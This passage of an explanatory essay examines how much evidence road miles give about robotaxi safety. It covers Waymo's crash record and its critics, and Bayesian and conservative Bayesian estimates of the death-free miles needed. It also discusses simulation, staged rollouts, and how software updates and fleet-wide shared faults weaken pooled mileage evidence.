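Some critics doubt that the available data can settle the matter. Zipper (2026) concluded "We Don't Know" in his Bloomberg article *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* Hawkins, in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reported that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Although his own researchers' results favoured Waymo, David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute, warned publicly that the present system of data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large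 expansion, according to Infobae.

Waymo replies that other researchers can check its results. It publishes its mileage by location, identifies each federal crash report it counted, and lets anyone download the figures behind its benchmarks. With this data, researchers can check Waymo's arithmetic, but they can't independently verify its mileage or assess companies that publish less.

Zipper's answer is right about deaths but too sceptical about injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates, because no plausible correction to the benchmark removes the whole difference between it and Waymo's injury crash rate.

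Critics whom Infobae does not name also object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, the results mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo answers that emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, and that rear-end crashes are about a quarter of all crashes. Emergency braking would then prevent only about one crash in eight, far short of the 82% reduction in injury crashes. And among common types of crash, Waymo's largest reduction is at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404.

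Waymo accepts that part of the reduction in injuries comes from some of its cars driving empty, but points out that their airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that opened an airbag in the Waymo were 95% less common than in the human benchmark. This is good evidence that empty seats are not the main explanation, though it doesn't measure how much they contribute to the reduction in injuries.

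Critics also worry that robotaxis will add traffic and so cause more crashes overall. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out the benefit, which it considers unrealistic. The threshold is even higher when robotaxis replace human driving, because a robotaxi with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile could drive more than five times as far as the car it replaced before it had as many injury crashes. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken a bus that runs anyway, every robotaxi mile is extra driving and adds some risk.

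Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual situations, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae. Waymo says that before each release, it decides in a separate review whether its cars are safe enough.

Koopman's concern is most serious for dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. Waymo recalled its software in late 2025 to fix the problem. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA later began to investigate whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Passing a stopped school bus doesn't add to a count of injury crashes unless the car hits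 someone, so a fleet could do it many times and still have an excellent injury-crash record.

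## Combining road miles with earlier evidence

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are still weak evidence about deaths, but a company has other evidence about its cars. Its engineers have simulated the cars' driving, checked parts of the design and seen how earlier systems performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the miles. Two 1993 papers on software in aircraft and other critical systems explain why the miles alone are not enough.

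### An even chance

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much to trust software that has run for some time without failing. They described an observer's beliefs about the unknown failure rate $\lambda$ with a probability distribution, called the prior before the test and the posterior after it. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior by multiplying the prior at each possible rate by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the observed record.

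Under the constant-rate model, a system with rate $\lambda$ has a chance of $e^{-\lambda t_0}$ of running for a time $t_0$ without failing. Suppose the observer has no idea of the rate and treats all values as equally likely. The posterior is then $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$, where the factor $t_0$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The chance of a further period $t$ without a failure is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over this posterior:

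$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the result is one half, so after a failure-free period this observer assigns only an even chance to another of the same length.

The same holds for miles. After 275 million miles without a death, the observer gives the fleet an even chance of driving another 275 million without one, and a one-in-eleven chance of driving another 2.75 billion. The observer is also 95% sure that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, which agrees with the classical test. This confidence is compatible with an even chance of a death in the next 275 million miles because human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so even a somewhat safer fleet would probably have one.

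Littlewood and Strigini admit that treating all failure rates as equally likely is unrealistic, but they argue that no other way of representing ignorance would make up for the shortage of evidence. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. An observer without prior beliefs would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or 114,000 years, to expect an even chance of another billion hours without failure. In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

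Matching human drivers' death rate is hundreds of times easier to demonstrate than meeting the aviation target, because their rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 270 per billion hours at 25 miles per hour. A large taxi fleet can therefore approach the required distance.

Finding and fixing faults during the test does not shorten it enough. In an earlier experiment, programmers had removed faults from a program, and its chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08%. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and estimated that the programmers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would have taken 340,000 years. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find, and removing it lowers the failure rate by less.

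Littlewood and Strigini show how strong prior belief has to be. In their example, an observer wants a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours, after a test of only a thousand. One prior that gives this result already puts the chance at 45.8% before the test, which raises it only to 50%. Strigini (2021) applied the same reasoning to the RAND study's 275 million miles and concluded that an assessor has to use everything that was known about a car before it started driving.

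### The most pessimistic prior

Using prior knowledge normally requires assigning a probability to every possible death rate. Few assessors could justify such a complete prior, and when deaths are rare its arbitrary details can determine the result. Zhao and colleagues avoid the need for one by using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the death rate is at or below an engineering goal $\epsilon$, plus a lower limit on the rate, which is above zero because even perfect software cannot prevent a burst tyre. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

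Suppose the claim is that the death rate is at most $p$, and the fleet has driven $n$ miles without a death. In the worst prior, the whole of $\theta$ sits at $\epsilon$, the highest rate that still meets the goal, since a death-free record would favour anything lower. The remaining $1-\theta$ sits just above $p$, where the fleet narrowly fails the claim and is hardest to distinguish from one that satisfies it. The confidence in the claim is then

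$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Setting this equal to the required confidence $c$ and solving for the miles gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

In Zhao and colleagues' example, $p$ is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\epsilon$ is a hundred times lower. With $c = 0.95$ and $\theta = 0.9$, the expression inside the logarithm is 19 × 1/9, or 2.11, and its logarithm is 0.747. Dividing that by $p-\epsilon$ (0.0000000108) gives a distance of 69 million miles. If $\theta$ is only 0.1, the expression is 19 × 9, or 171, and the distance is 476 million miles.

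The formula also gives the distance for other priors. These are the death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers:

| Prior confidence that the fleet meets its goal | Goal: 100 times safer than human drivers | Goal: twice as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 943 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 540 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 137 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

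An assessor who thinks there is a 50% chance that the fleet is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND's classical test requires. A more sceptical assessor would need to see more miles than that.

The last row of the table also shows how much the argument relies on the prior. An assessor who starts 95% sure that the cars are safer than human drivers needs no miles to be 95% sure that they are no worse. At $\theta = 0.9$, the assessor starts 90% sure of a much stronger claim than the one under test, and the 69 million miles add only the last five percentage points of confidence.

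No number of road miles can support a claim that the rate is below $\epsilon$. The assessor has given a probability $\theta$ that the rate is at or below $\epsilon$, but has not said how far below it might be. The prior could therefore put all of $\theta$ at exactly $\epsilon$ and none on lower rates. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, so a rate with zero prior probability still has zero probability after any number of miles. To claim a lower rate, the assessor needs other evidence to justify a prior belief in a stricter bound.

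### What a death costs

Deaths change the worst prior. They are least likely in the safest fleet that the assessor allows for, so the whole of $\theta$ moves from the goal to the floor. Zhao and colleagues set this floor, $p_l$, at one death per thousand trillion miles. After $k$ deaths, unless they are so spread out that they fit the goal, the distance becomes

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p}\left[k\ln\!\left(\frac{p}{p_l}\right) + \ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)\right]$$

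Zhao and colleagues worked out an example with 43 deaths, the average number for a fleet 20% safer than human drivers over the 5 billion miles that RAND's classical test requires. With $\theta = 0.9$, conservative Bayesian inference requires 79 billion miles. However, that distance supports the claim that the fleet is at least 20% safer than human drivers, while the classical test supports only the claim that it is safer. For the weaker claim, the Bayesian distance falls to about 64 billion miles, still roughly 13 times the classical one.

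Each death also adds about 1.5 billion miles to the distance required for parity with human drivers when $\theta = 0.9$. A company that had just reached 69 million death-free miles would have to drive more than twenty times that distance again after its first death, even if it attributed the death to chance and changed nothing. By comparison, allowing for one death in the classical test raises the required distance from 275 million miles to 435 million.

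The floor accounts for much of this mileage. If it were a thousand times higher, the required distance would fall from 79 billion miles to 45 billion. The floor matters even more when assessing Waymo's record, which includes two fatal crashes with one death each. With Zhao and colleagues' floor and goal, an assessor who began 90% confident would be left with almost no confidence that Waymo matches the national death rate.

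But other people's driving put the Waymo in danger in both crashes, and no software could reduce such deaths to one per thousand trillion miles. A count that includes them needs a higher floor and a less ambitious goal. Suppose the benchmark is 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million miles, the rate in the Insurance Institute's cities, and on the same scale the goal is 0.5 and the floor is 0.2. The assessor's confidence that Waymo is no worse than the benchmark would then rise from 90% to about 94%. That goal and floor are invented, and the conclusion depends on them, so reasonable people who chose different values could reach different conclusions.

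### Where the prior confidence comes from

Zhao and colleagues justify a high $\theta$ mainly by pointing to a separate safety monitor that can overrule the driving software. Nobody can yet prove that a large machine-learning system drives correctly. A monitor that only has to bring the car to a safe stop may be simple enough to work without machine learning, which would let engineers check it by conventional methods.

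Adding a monitor also splits a very demanding safety target between the monitor and the driving software. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear guideline that limits the reliability claimed for safety software to one failure in 10,000 demands. If a car's monitor were that reliable, the driving software could make one potentially fatal mistake every 920,000 miles and the car would still meet the goal of a hundredfold improvement over human drivers. By the rule of three, about 2.8 million miles without such a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the software meets this rate.

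The calculation works only if the monitor fails independently of the driving software. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for any program. If the monitor uses the car's cameras, glare may hide a pedestrian from both it and the driving software. In a set of template safety arguments for Britain's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the monitor into three guards, one each for the surroundings, the system's health and its behaviour. They also have the assessor list "defeaters", reasons why each claim might be false, and address them openly.

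Formal proof can also add confidence, but it applies to a description of the software and its surroundings. For example, a proof that a car will stop for every detected object does not show that its sensors will detect every object.

Past projects give less support than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded on all $n$ of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next one at

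$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

A 90% chance therefore requires eight successes out of eight. In Zhao and colleagues' example, that means eight similar cars, each found to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. Showing this for one car would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. Past evidence can justify confidence in a more modest goal, but no driverless car has a long enough record to support this one.

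Careful assessments can also be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Strigini (2025) calculated how much a small doubt can raise the estimated risk. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the chance of an accident per mission is one in ten million, but it could be one in a hundred if they are wrong. The average chance is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt.

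Strigini's remedy is to add a backup claim that even if the main argument is wrong, the risk is no worse than, say, one in 10,000. Engineers often have evidence for such a claim, and it lowers the average risk to about one in 100,000. A long record of safe driving also helps, because a very dangerous system would probably have had an accident by then.

### Evidence from simulation

Zhao and colleagues use simulation as evidence for $\theta$ rather than counting simulated miles as real ones, so the weight of that evidence depends on how far the assessor trusts the simulator. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, 36 times RAND's 275 million, so counting them as real would have settled the matter before most of its driverless taxis existed.

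Faster testing can save a great deal of time for systems that rarely receive inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a flight computer with ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to reach one expected failure at the aviation target. A system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Cars also receive many inputs a second, but most of their miles are uneventful, and a simulator can skip those to concentrate on dangerous moments.

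The crash rate is still recoverable if someone knows how often those moments occur. If scenario $x$ happens $f(x)$ times per mile, and the car crashes in a fraction $c(x)$ of cases, then

$$\text{crash rate} = \sum_x f(x)\,c(x)$$

Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every million miles, and the driverless car crashes in one of every thousand such cases. That makes one crash per billion miles. Seeing 100 of these crashes would take 100 billion miles on the road, but only 100,000 simulated cut-ins. This is a simple case of importance sampling, in which testers make rare events more common in the test and then adjust the results to reflect how often those events actually occur.

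Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, automated the search for dangerous moments. They trained the surrounding simulated cars to make hostile manoeuvres when these mattered most, and weighted the results by how often real drivers behave that way. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tried the method with a real automated car on test tracks with virtual traffic.

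The correction is only as accurate as its inputs. If sharp cut-ins really happen three times per million miles, the crash rate from them is three times the estimate. If the simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, $c(x)$ is too low. The sum also omits any scenario that nobody thought of or that the simulator cannot produce, however dangerous it is.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* argues that current practice has not solved these problems. Testers often measure coverage, the share of listed scenarios they have tried, but they cannot tell from 100% coverage how often the car will crash. They also lack a principled rule for when to stop testing. The paper proposes estimating the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real driving, which requires weights like $f(x)$.

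Finding many faults does not necessarily make a car much safer either. A study of large IBM systems found many faults that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini put these at about a third of all the faults, and the 2025 paper puts them at over 60%. Testers who looked for unusual scenarios might find dozens of such rare faults and miss one that causes a crash every few years. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often first, and the 2025 paper concludes that neither kind of testing is always better.

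Road tests can also check a simulation's predictions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the rule in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking. The standard uses the same calculation as the rule of three but counts hazardous behaviour instead of deaths, so the required distance can be short enough to drive in practice. The testers must also argue that their routes cover the relevant hazards, including unknown ones, because the calculation cannot show this.

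### Expanding in stages

Companies often start with a few cars and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, gave this practice a mathematical basis. They calculate how likely a car is to avoid accidents over a limited period ahead, instead of trying to prove that it will be safe over its whole life. Each safe period then supports a next one that is longer or involves more cars.

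As a simplified example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a fleet will practically never cause a death, and allows for any death rate in the remaining 10%. Once the fleet has driven some distance without a death, its chance of driving the same distance again without one is at least 97%, even under the worst prior. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who had no prior beliefs, gave it 50%. If the fleet instead expanded until it had covered ten times its original distance, the minimum would fall to 93%. Smaller steps limit the risk at each stage, because the company can stop if a death occurs.

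*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* cites Bishop and colleagues' argument that some bootstrapping is inevitable. Any safety claim made before deployment may be wrong, so the first period of real use is always partly a test.

One weakness is that early stages detect only very dangerous systems. A fleet twice as deadly as human drivers would still have an 80% chance of driving 10 million miles without a death. It could pass several stages and reach many people before anyone noticed. The guarantee also depends on the starting belief. With 50% confidence instead of 90%, the chance of a death when the fleet doubles its distance could be as high as 17%. And past miles are evidence for the next stage only if the cars and their surroundings stay much the same. Zhao and colleagues adapt their method to updated software and new cities, but this requires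 another prior belief about the effect of the change.

### Deploying before the evidence is in

*The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report (Kalra and Groves, 2017), argues for accepting more uncertainty. It compares policies that allow driverless cars to be sold once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. In nearly all the simulated futures, the 10% policy saved more lives, because people kept dying in human-driven cars while the stricter policies kept driverless cars off the market. If cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of American driving, they would prevent roughly 330 deaths a year at the 2013 rate.

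It is hard to know that the cars have become 10% safer, because detecting an improvement that small takes about 51 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula. A regulator applying the policy could not tell such a fleet from one that was 10% more dangerous, which would cause 330 extra deaths a year instead of preventing them.

Supporters of early deployment can reply that a regulator should compare expected deaths instead of waiting for 95% confidence. That comparison takes far fewer miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate the worst-case average death rate for an assessor with the same partial beliefs as before. With 90% prior confidence in a hundredfold improvement, this average falls to the human rate after about 3.6 million death-free miles, compared with 69 million for 95% confidence. With 10% prior confidence, it takes about 100 million miles instead of 476 million.

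The low figure again depends on 90% confidence, which no existing record can justify. The average can also be the same for a fleet that is certainly a little safer than human drivers and for one that might be either very safe or dangerous. Strigini (2023) observes that people may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, yet feel uneasy when the probability itself is uncertain. Pedestrians and other drivers have particular reason to object, since they would share the risk without having chosen to ride in the cars.

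## When the software changes during the count

A fleet's total mileage is evidence about one system only if the same system drove all of it. The constant-rate model assumes that every mile carries the same chance of failure, but a new software version may change that chance. Developers regularly release new versions as they correct faults and retrain the neural networks on new driving data. Bloomfield and colleagues say that road tests can support a reliability claim only if the cars run the same version throughout.

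Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so it needs about 69 weeks to cover the 275 million miles of RAND's shortest test. If each software version stayed on the road for six weeks, it would collect 24 million miles, less than a tenth of that distance. A version as deadly as human drivers would have a 77% chance of driving 24 million miles without a death.

The six weeks are an assumption. Waymo publishes its mileage by city and not by software version, so outsiders can't tell how far each version drove. Federal crash report forms have a field for the software version, but NHTSA lets companies keep it confidential.

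Waymo's vehicles have changed too. The company began its driverless service in Phoenix with Chrysler minivans and later moved to electric Jaguars with newer sensors. In 2024 it presented a sixth generation of its system, with 13 cameras instead of 29. New sensors change the data the software receives, so even the same program might behave differently in a new vehicle.

A company could freeze its software for 69 weeks so that all the counted miles came from the same version, but it would leave known faults unrepaired in vehicles on public roads during that time.

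The problem is much smaller for common events. Over 24 million miles, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate, while Waymo would have 16 at its own average rate. That distance can be enough to show that a single version has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and to detect a large deterioration. Suppose Waymo investigated any version that had 24 or more injury crashes over that distance. About 4% of versions with the average crash rate would trigger a false alarm. The rule would catch a version with twice the average rate about 95% of the time, but one with a rate 50% above average only a little over half the time.

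### What a pooled rate measures

Adding up the miles and crashes of several versions gives an average, weighted by how far each version drove. If version $i$ has an event rate of $\lambda_i$ and drove a share $w_i$ of the miles, the pooled rate estimates

$$\bar{\lambda} = \sum_i w_i\lambda_i$$

If crashes are independent, the total count across software versions still follows a Poisson distribution, so the usual confidence intervals remain correct for the average crash rate, weighted by the miles each version drove, but they may be badly wrong for any one version.

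Suppose one version has ten times the injury crash rate of the others and drives 2% of the miles. The average rate is then 0.98 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 times that of the other versions. In Waymo's record, 2% is about 5.4 million miles, or nine or ten days of driving at the current pace. If the other versions had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, the bad version would have 80% more, but the pooled reduction would still be 79%.

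A rate pooled across software versions fairly summarizes the harm the fleet did to people on the road over the whole period, but it predicts next month's harm poorly if the fleet is now running the more dangerous version.

If developers count the miles driven on an old software version, they also have to count its crashes, including those whose causes an update has since fixed. Otherwise, a company that fixed the cause of every crash would always have a perfect record, however often its cars crashed.

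### Does every update restart the count?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a 2017 paper by researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, argues that changing the driving policy means repeating the road test on the same scale. The driving policy is the part of the software that decides how the car moves. Engineers can test new sensing software on old recordings because the cameras would have seen the same things whichever version was running. But a new driving policy would have moved the car differently, and other road users would have reacted differently, so the old recordings no longer show what would have happened. Repeating the test is impossible with Mobileye's target of 30 billion miles.

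A simulator doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a simulator predicts the old policy's accident rate almost perfectly, but the new policy occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not model that confusion, and its accuracy on the old policy would not have revealed the gap. Mobileye's researchers used this argument to support their own alternative, a set of formal rules for safe driving.

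A good record guarantees nothing about the next version of the software, but old miles can still be useful evidence. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021), Salako, Strigini and Zhao accept that a small change can drastically reduce reliability, but say this is rare. They consider past operation only slightly less relevant after a small change, though it is hard to work out how much less.

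Zhao and colleagues also describe a case in which updates would hardly matter. If a simple safety monitor prevents most accidents and stays the same, the car's accident rate might stay roughly constant while the driving software changes. They treat this as a first approximation, because new driving software makes new kinds of mistakes, and the monitor may be worse at catching those.

### Giving old miles partial credit

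The usual reply to Mobileye is that developers update their software to improve it, so the old miles understate how safe the new version is. Waymo's record neither confirms nor refutes this. Its reduction in injury crashes has stayed between 79% and 85% since 2023, with no steady decline and no clear improvement. The fleet's expansion into new cities during that time could have hidden an improvement.

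Zhao and colleagues tested the reply by extending conservative Bayesian inference to two versions. Version A has driven $n_A$ miles without a death and its replacement, version B, has driven $n_B$. As in their single-version example, the assessor is 90% confident ($\theta = 0.9$) that A meets the goal $\epsilon$ of being a hundred times safer than human drivers, and has confidence $\phi$ that B is no worse than A. The assessor wants to claim that B is at least as safe as human drivers, whose death rate is $p$.

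The worst prior allows only three possibilities:

- Both versions exactly meet the goal. This has a probability of $\phi+\theta-1$.
- Both versions are just worse than human drivers. This has a probability of $1-\theta$.
- Version A is as safe as any car could be, with a death rate of $p_l$, but the update has made B just worse than human drivers. This has a probability of $1-\phi$.

After the death-free miles, the confidence in version B is

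$$\frac{(\phi+\theta-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\phi+\theta-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\phi)(1-p_l)^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}}$$

If A has driven 69 million miles and the assessor is certain that B is no worse, B needs no miles of its own to reach 95% confidence. With 99% certainty, B needs about 19 million, so a 1% doubt costs nearly five weeks of driving at Waymo's pace. With 80% certainty, Zhao and colleagues put the distance at around 170 million miles, and solving the formula gives 177 million. These are the results for other distances:

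| Death-free miles by version A | B certainly no worse | 99% confident | 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 million | 177 million |
| 275 million | 0 | 0 | 162 million |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 167 million |
| 20 billion | 0 | 59 million | 359 million |

An assessor who is 80% confident in the update has to see far more than the 69 million miles that would have been enough for A alone, even though A has a good record. This is because the assessor had a direct reason to trust A, such as a well-tested monitor, but trusts B only because of its relation to A. If the same reason applies to B, the assessor should say so and include it in the assessment.

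In the last two rows, more good driving by A increases the miles that B needs, which is also counterintuitive. At first, A's death-free miles make it less likely that both versions are worse than human drivers, so B needs fewer miles. Once that possibility has almost disappeared, further miles mainly suggest that A is even safer than its goal. Under the worst prior, A is that safe only if the update made B worse, so A's additional miles increase the number B needs. With 80% confidence, this increase starts when A has driven about 358 million miles, but it is tiny until A has driven billions. With 99% confidence, B needs no miles until A has driven about 14 billion. No driverless fleet has driven nearly that far, so for now the effect is mostly a warning that "B is probably no worse than A" is a weaker statement than it sounds.

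### What kind of improvement?

Salako and colleagues assumed the assessor had the same 90% confidence in both versions. They rounded the human death rate to one per 100 million miles. At that rate, a single version needs 75.5 million death-free miles. If A has driven that far and the assessor is 95% confident that B is no worse, B needs about 51 million miles under their formula. B's requirement is lowest, at about 17 million miles, when A has driven 460 million, and it rises again if A has driven farther.

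They also distinguish three reasons for believing that B is safer than A. The developer may have built B from scratch with better methods, in which case B is probably safer but could be an unusually poor product of a good process. B may instead be A with known faults removed, in which case the main doubt is whether the repairs introduced new faults. Or B may be A with an independent safety monitor added, so that B should fail only in situations where A would also have failed. This last reason is usually the strongest. Retraining a neural network fits none of these cases well, because it can change the car's behavior in situations the developer didn't mean to affect.

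In Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, the researchers removed the strange reversal by using a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be confident to the degree $\phi$ that B is no worse than A whatever A's true death rate is. Evidence that A is extremely safe then no longer suggests that the update did harm. As A's miles grow without limit, the confidence in B approaches

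$$\frac{\phi(1-\epsilon)^{n_B}}{\phi(1-\epsilon)^{n_B}+(1-\phi)(1-p)^{n_B}}$$

Before B has driven at all, this is $\phi$. An assessor who is 90% sure that an update did no harm can therefore be at most 90% sure of the new version from the old version's miles alone, however many there are. To reach 95%, B itself would have to drive 69 million miles, under Zhao and colleagues' goal and benchmark.

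*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) found the same limit for a car that had driven in winter and would now drive in summer, with 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, adding 1,000 from winter raised the confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, as much as about 120 more summer scenarios would have. The researchers object to the usual practice of either counting old evidence in full or discarding it, but they leave software updates to future work.

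The result now depends on $\phi$, which Salako and colleagues suggest basing on how often similar changes have reduced safety in the past. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past projects, 95% confidence that the next update is harmless would require 18 past updates, all harmless, and 99% would require 98. At one update every six weeks, 98 updates take more than 11 years. 24 million miles are also far too few to establish that any one of those updates did not raise the death rate.

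Small doubts about each update also add up. With a new version every six weeks, 275 million miles would span 11 updates. If each update independently had a 99% chance of doing no harm, the chance that none of the 11 did harm would be about 90%. The 2022 paper describes its results as a first step towards handling a series of changes, and notes that some updates aim to improve performance instead of safety. For example, a developer might make the cars less hesitant at junctions, which might not make them safer.

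### Proven in use

Engineering standards have long had rules for this problem. A "proven in use" argument relies on a component's past operation instead of, or in addition to, evidence about how engineers developed it. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation only from an identical system under identical conditions of use. The record of a slightly different version doesn't count, however good it is. They think one could reasonably call this rule too severe, since it excludes relevant evidence where evidence is scarcest.

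ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, is a little more flexible. It allows the argument for a product that is identical to one already in use or has much in common with it, but the manufacturer must assess the effect of any changes. Salako and Muhammad note that the standard also sets requirements for managing changes and for justifying confidence in existing software components.

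The required distances are long even if the software never changes. For components at the strictest safety level, ISO 26262 requires 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident, which gives 70% confidence that such incidents occur less than once per billion hours. A part installed in a million cars that each drive for an hour a day would reach that total in a little over three years. A robotaxi fleet averaging 25 miles per hour would have to drive 30 billion miles. The rule suits parts that manufacturers install in large numbers and rarely alter, so it is a poor fit for driving software that changes every few weeks.

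### What release checks can establish

Developers use evidence besides mileage when they release an update, normally beginning with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the new version still passes them. These tests are good at catching the return of an old fault, but they can't provide a failure rate, because the developers have already used the results to change the software. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* explains that this dependence between the software and the tests biases any estimate. A version that passes all of 10,000 familiar tests may still fail often in situations the tests leave out.

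The paper proposes running both versions on randomly chosen inputs from real use and estimating the difference between them:

$$P(\text{B fails}) = P(\text{A fails}) + P(\text{only B fails}) - P(\text{only A fails})$$

Engineers then mainly have to check the scenes where the two versions behave differently. If the versions differ in one scene out of a thousand, a million scenes require about a thousand judgements. But the result is no better than the original estimate for A, and for deaths that estimate is itself in doubt.

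Replay applies a similar idea to driving. Engineers feed recorded sensor data to the new version and look for places where it would have acted differently. This works well for sensing, as Mobileye's argument implies. For the driving policy, it works only for a few seconds. After that, engineers need a model of how other people would have reacted, like the one Schwall and colleagues used for takeovers. Replay also covers only situations the fleet has already encountered.

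Regulators mostly check the process for managing updates. In countries that apply United Nations Regulation 156, manufacturers must have an approved system for managing software updates and must consult the approval authority if an update affects something it has approved. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate or demand a recall afterwards. Neither approach requires a new count of miles after an update. A developer's intention to improve the software does not show that an update worked. In a case NHTSA investigated, Waymo's cars reportedly kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to fix the problem.

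The final check is a staged rollout, in which a developer gives the new version to a small part of the fleet first, much as Bishop and colleagues recommend for new fleets. Suppose Waymo ran a new version on 5% of its cars for two weeks, or about 400,000 miles. At the rate in the Insurance Institute's data, those cars would have about three reported contacts of any kind, most of them trivial. At ten times that rate, they would have about 30, and the company would notice at once. But if it investigated only after seven or more contacts, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time even if the rate hadn't changed, it would detect a doubled rate only about 40% of the time.

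Deaths would almost never reveal a problem at this stage. Even a version ten times as deadly as human drivers would have only about a 4% chance of killing anyone in 400,000 miles. If its minor crashes looked normal, it would probably pass, and the company would install it in every car.

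## Faults shared by a whole fleet

When a company installs new software in every car, the whole fleet gets the same mistakes. Cars can also share faults in their maps or remote services. These shared faults cast doubt on the assumption that each mile is independent of the others, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge may not hold.

Many miles repeat the same situations, so they provide less evidence than the same number of varied miles would. A single cause, such as a power cut, can also affect many cars at the same time. These two problems need different calculations.

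### Miles that repeat one another

Suppose 1,000 robotaxis with identical software drive through each of 1,000 junctions 1,000 times, making a million passes in total. If the software misreads an unusual lane marking at one junction, many of the cars that go through it will make the same mistake. After the first few hundred successful passes through a junction, the thousandth adds little evidence.

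Survey statisticians have the same problem when they question many pupils from each school, because pupils at one school tend to give similar answers. They correct for it with the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of observations in each group, and $\rho$ measures how alike results within a group are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Dividing the total number of observations by $D$ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

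In the junction example, $m$ is 1,000. If $\rho$ is only 0.01, $D$ is about 11, and the million passes are equivalent to about 91,000 independent ones. If $\rho$ is 1, they are equivalent to 1,000, one for each junction. More driving through the same junctions hardly helps. With $\rho$ at 0.01, ten million passes would be equivalent to about 99,000 independent ones, and the equivalent number could never exceed 100,000.

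This loss matters when someone uses the record to predict how the cars will handle other junctions. If the cars will only drive through the same thousand junctions in the same conditions, the repeated passes are directly relevant.

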